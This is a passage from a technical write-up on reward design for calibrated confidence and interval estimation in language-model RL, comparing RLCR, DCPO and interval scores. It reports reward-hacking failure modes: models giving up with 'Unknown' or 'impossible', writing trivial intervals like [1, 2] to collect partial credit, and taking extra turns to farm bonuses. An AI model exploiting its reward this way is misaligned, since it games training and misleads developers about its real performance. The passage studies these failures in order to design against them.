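|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
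| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log, weight 1 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

With the Brier or log score alone, the model stopped answering correctly altogether. The warm start did not prevent this, because the problem was the behavior the reward encouraged. Models trained on the unsafe rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

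The results for weight 2 fit the theory on the modified HotpotQA, where the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easiest questions and more than half on the hardest. They fit less well elsewhere. On DeepMath the model gave up on every question, including the easiest third, where training for correctness alone reached 53%. On BigMath it kept trying even on the hardest third, where it was right only 32% of the time. This may be because giving up spreads between questions, as "impossible" probably spread between budget probes. If most questions in a dataset are below the threshold, the same non-answer is reinforced on nearly all of them.

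The weight of 1 looks safe here, with an ECE of 0.02 on BigMath after RL. But the guarantee covers only which policy earns the most reward, and a model can go wrong before reaching that policy. The 3B search agent that Xuan and colleagues trained with the same reward lost half its accuracy. At a stated confidence of c, this reward gives a right answer 2c more than a wrong one. That gap is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, so a model that has learned to state low confidence earns little extra for being right. Xuan and colleagues' own reward, MSCR, keeps the gap at 1 or more.

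The same weakness may explain why accuracy on DeepMath was only 26.4% with one of the rewards that meet all three conditions, even though that reward should not encourage deliberate errors. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence severely. At a confidence of 0.1, the reward for a right answer is about 0.105 higher than for a wrong one, roughly half the difference under RLCR.

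### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

Because RLCR combines correctness and calibration in one reward, the confidence score also changes how the model reasons. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this makes the two goals conflict. They assume that an overconfident model's more confident responses are also more often right. Under this assumption, an update that lowers average confidence also lowers accuracy, because it makes those responses less likely. They prove that the most direct update for one goal sets back the other, but they don't prove that a model can't reach both.

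Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness. The tokens after it get one based on −|c − target|, where the target blends the response's own result with the success rate of its group, as in CalibSFT. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with eight responses per question and describe no SFT stage. These are averages over five maths tests:

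| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate signals | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO, target from the group only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target from the response only | 58.7% | 0.138 |

Separating the signals helped DCPO on both measures. But its advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy, and more than half of that accuracy advantage comes from two AIME exams with 30 problems each. RLCR had nearly the same ECE even though it mixes the signals. DCPO also showed no clear advantage in calibration in Wang and colleagues' runs without a warm start.

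Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the blend uses equal weights, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Stating 0.7 gives an average distance from the target of 0.21, while stating 0.85 gives 0.15, so the reward favours overconfidence. A target from the group alone would remove this incentive, but it made ECE worse in the experiment, so the theory explains only part of the result.

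The separation is also incomplete. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) notes that both signals still update the same parameters, so training the confidence can change the reasoning indirectly.

### An ideal forecaster with low coverage

Even an ideal forecaster could have low interval coverage when the reward is coverage times tightness. Lin and colleagues use this reward, and coverage reached only 47% after SFT and RL. They describe interval estimation as a reasoning problem partly because of that result, but the reward could also explain it.

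Here is an illustration, which comes from none of the papers. Suppose the number of tokens remaining is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500, and nothing in the record narrows it down. The range is as wide as its mean. An interval of width w within it has a w/1000 chance of containing the true figure, and its tightness is about 1 − w/1000. The expected score is therefore about

(w/1000) × (1 − w/1000)

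If we approximate by dividing the interval's width w by the mean instead of the true figure, the expected score is highest when w is 500, which covers half the range. The exact calculation gives a best interval of about [963, 1500], with 54% coverage and an expected score of 0.30. The interval [550, 1450] has 90% coverage but an expected score of only 0.12.

The ideal forecaster's interval sits at the top of the range because tightness earns more reward when the true figure is large. The interval's midpoint would have a median error of 23%, and the worst tenth of errors would exceed 100%. Lin and colleagues' run that started from the ±30% model had 47% coverage, a median error of 28%, and errors of 88% or more in the worst tenth.

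That run's forecasts could therefore be close to the best possible under this much uncertainty, or they could be poor forecasts made under less uncertainty. If the range were only half as wide as its mean, the best interval would cover nearly all of the range. Restarting the agent many times from the same position would show how much uncertainty there is.

### Charging for the distance of a miss

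A developer who wants a particular level of coverage can use the interval score, which *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) traces back to work from 1968 and 1972. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, derive it from the scoring of quantiles. For an interval [l, u] that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the cost is

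(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the interval misses)

If the interval contains the true value, the penalty is just the interval's width. The expected penalty is lowest when the true value has an α/2 chance of falling below the interval and the same chance of falling above it. In the illustration, the best 80% interval is [600, 1400].

In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery show why average width and coverage are not enough to judge interval forecasts. One method had almost exactly 95% coverage and narrower intervals than the standard method, averaging 3.79 wide against 4.00. It did this by shrinking its interval to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. It did worse than the standard method on the interval score, averaging 10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better.

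The next table shows how four intervals score for a probe with 1,000 tokens remaining. Higher is better in the first column of numbers, and lower is better in the other two.

| Interval | Coverage times tightness | Cost, 80% interval | Cost, 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| [900, 1100] | 0.8 | 200 | 200 |
| [700, 1300] | 0.4 | 600 | 600 |
| [600, 950] | 0 | 850 | 550 |
| [300, 500] | 0 | 5,200 | 2,200 |

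If the true value is 1,000 tokens, the interval [600, 950] misses by 50 tokens and [300, 500] misses by 500. A reward of coverage times tightness gives both intervals 0. The interval score gives the nearer miss a clearly better result, so GRPO could reinforce it even if no interval in the group contained the true value.

Using this score for budget estimates would need some care, because costs make every interval's reward negative. If "impossible" still earned 0 on a finishable probe, it would beat every interval, and the deliberate error would be back in another form. One fix is to divide the cost by the 2,500-token limit and subtract the result from 1. (Dividing by the true figure would distort the score, because the true figure depends on the outcome.)

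With an 80% interval, the near miss [600, 950] would then earn 0.66, but [300, 500] would earn −1.08, still less than answering "impossible" would. The untrained budget model's median error was 65.5%, so many of its intervals would have been about as bad as [300, 500]. With a 50% interval, [300, 500] would earn 0.12. A developer could start with 50% intervals and raise the target later, though nobody appears to have tried this on budget estimates.

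### Paying for format and for partial success

A format reward gives a model credit for output that a program can read, whether or not the estimate is good. Tan and colleagues gave the 3B model up to 2.8 for format but at most 1 for a right answer. The format reward included 1 for a valid confidence and 0.1 for each tag that appeared exactly once. Small rewards like these let a model improve one part of the format at a time.

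Tan and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 E2B without SFT, using a format reward of 5 because lower values risked collapse. A reward this large does not outweigh the reward for accurate estimates for long, because it has no effect once all the answers in a group are valid. They did not use group normalisation, which would shrink the reward differences between good and bad estimates while a group contains both valid and invalid answers.

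A format reward would probably not have kept the budget runs from failing. It would have discouraged unreadable output, but "impossible" is a valid answer and would have received the same reward as an interval.

Partial credit for the right verdict might have helped more. If any interval on a finishable probe earned 0.2 for its correct verdict, plus any reward for a hit, a model that always wrote intervals would average 0.1 even if it never hit. A model that always answered "impossible" would average the same, so any hits would give the model that wrote intervals a higher average.

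But the model could also exploit this credit by writing [1, 2] on every finishable probe. It would collect the 0.2 without estimating anything, and training would stall again. Credit that depends on the distance of the miss would make this less rewarding, since [1, 2] would miss badly on almost every probe.

Bonuses for agents that act over many turns need more caution. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which attempts a reward favours, and that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts. For example, an agent given a small bonus for each valid budget estimate it made while working could increase its total reward by taking more turns.

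### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

One kind of reward shaping avoids such side effects. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any measure of how promising the state looks. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards.

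Suppose γ is 1 and the potential in Sokoban is minus the number of pushes a box still needs to reach its target. Each push towards the target then adds 1 to the reward and each push away subtracts 1, so moving the box back and forth gains nothing. If the agent instead got a bonus for each push towards the target and no penalty for pushes away, it could collect reward forever by moving the box back and forth.

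For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that final states must have a potential of zero. Every attempt in the example then earns a total of 6 from shaping, whether or not it solves the task. The agent gets earlier feedback, but the ranking of complete attempts does not change. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward may change which policy is best.

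The extra reward does not help the model learn to estimate budgets. The model sees a probe, writes one answer, and the task ends. The final potential is zero, so the extra reward is −Φ(probe). All 16 answers in the group receive this same amount, so their advantages don't change. Treating each token as a step would not help either, because the extra reward would still add up to the same total for every answer, and GRPO uses only the total.

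For a one-step estimate, partial credit either has no effect or changes how the reward ranks answers. No general theorem guarantees that the change is harmless, so the developer has to work out which answer the new reward favours. The interval score favours the right answer if the aim is a central interval with a chosen coverage. If the aim is the shortest interval with that coverage, no score does so in general, according to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*.

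### Answers the model never writes

A reward can reinforce only the answers that the model writes. Raising the reward for a usable interval from 1.8 to 18 therefore has no effect when no answer in the group contains one, and with group normalisation it has almost no effect even when one does.

A graded reward helps when the model's answers have the right form but are inaccurate. The untrained budget model wrote some intervals, so a score based on distance could have compared them. Thieme's gene model wrote no readable predictions, so scoring predictions could not have distinguished its answers. Credit for individual tags might have helped, but only if some answers contained some of the tags.

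Beyond that point, the developer has to change what the model writes, through SFT, a hint in the prompt, a simpler format, or a program that blocks tokens that would break the format. Tan and colleagues used such a program with Qwen3-4B without SFT, but found that it made Gemma's formatting worse. The program can make a model write two numbers in brackets, but the model still has to choose the numbers.
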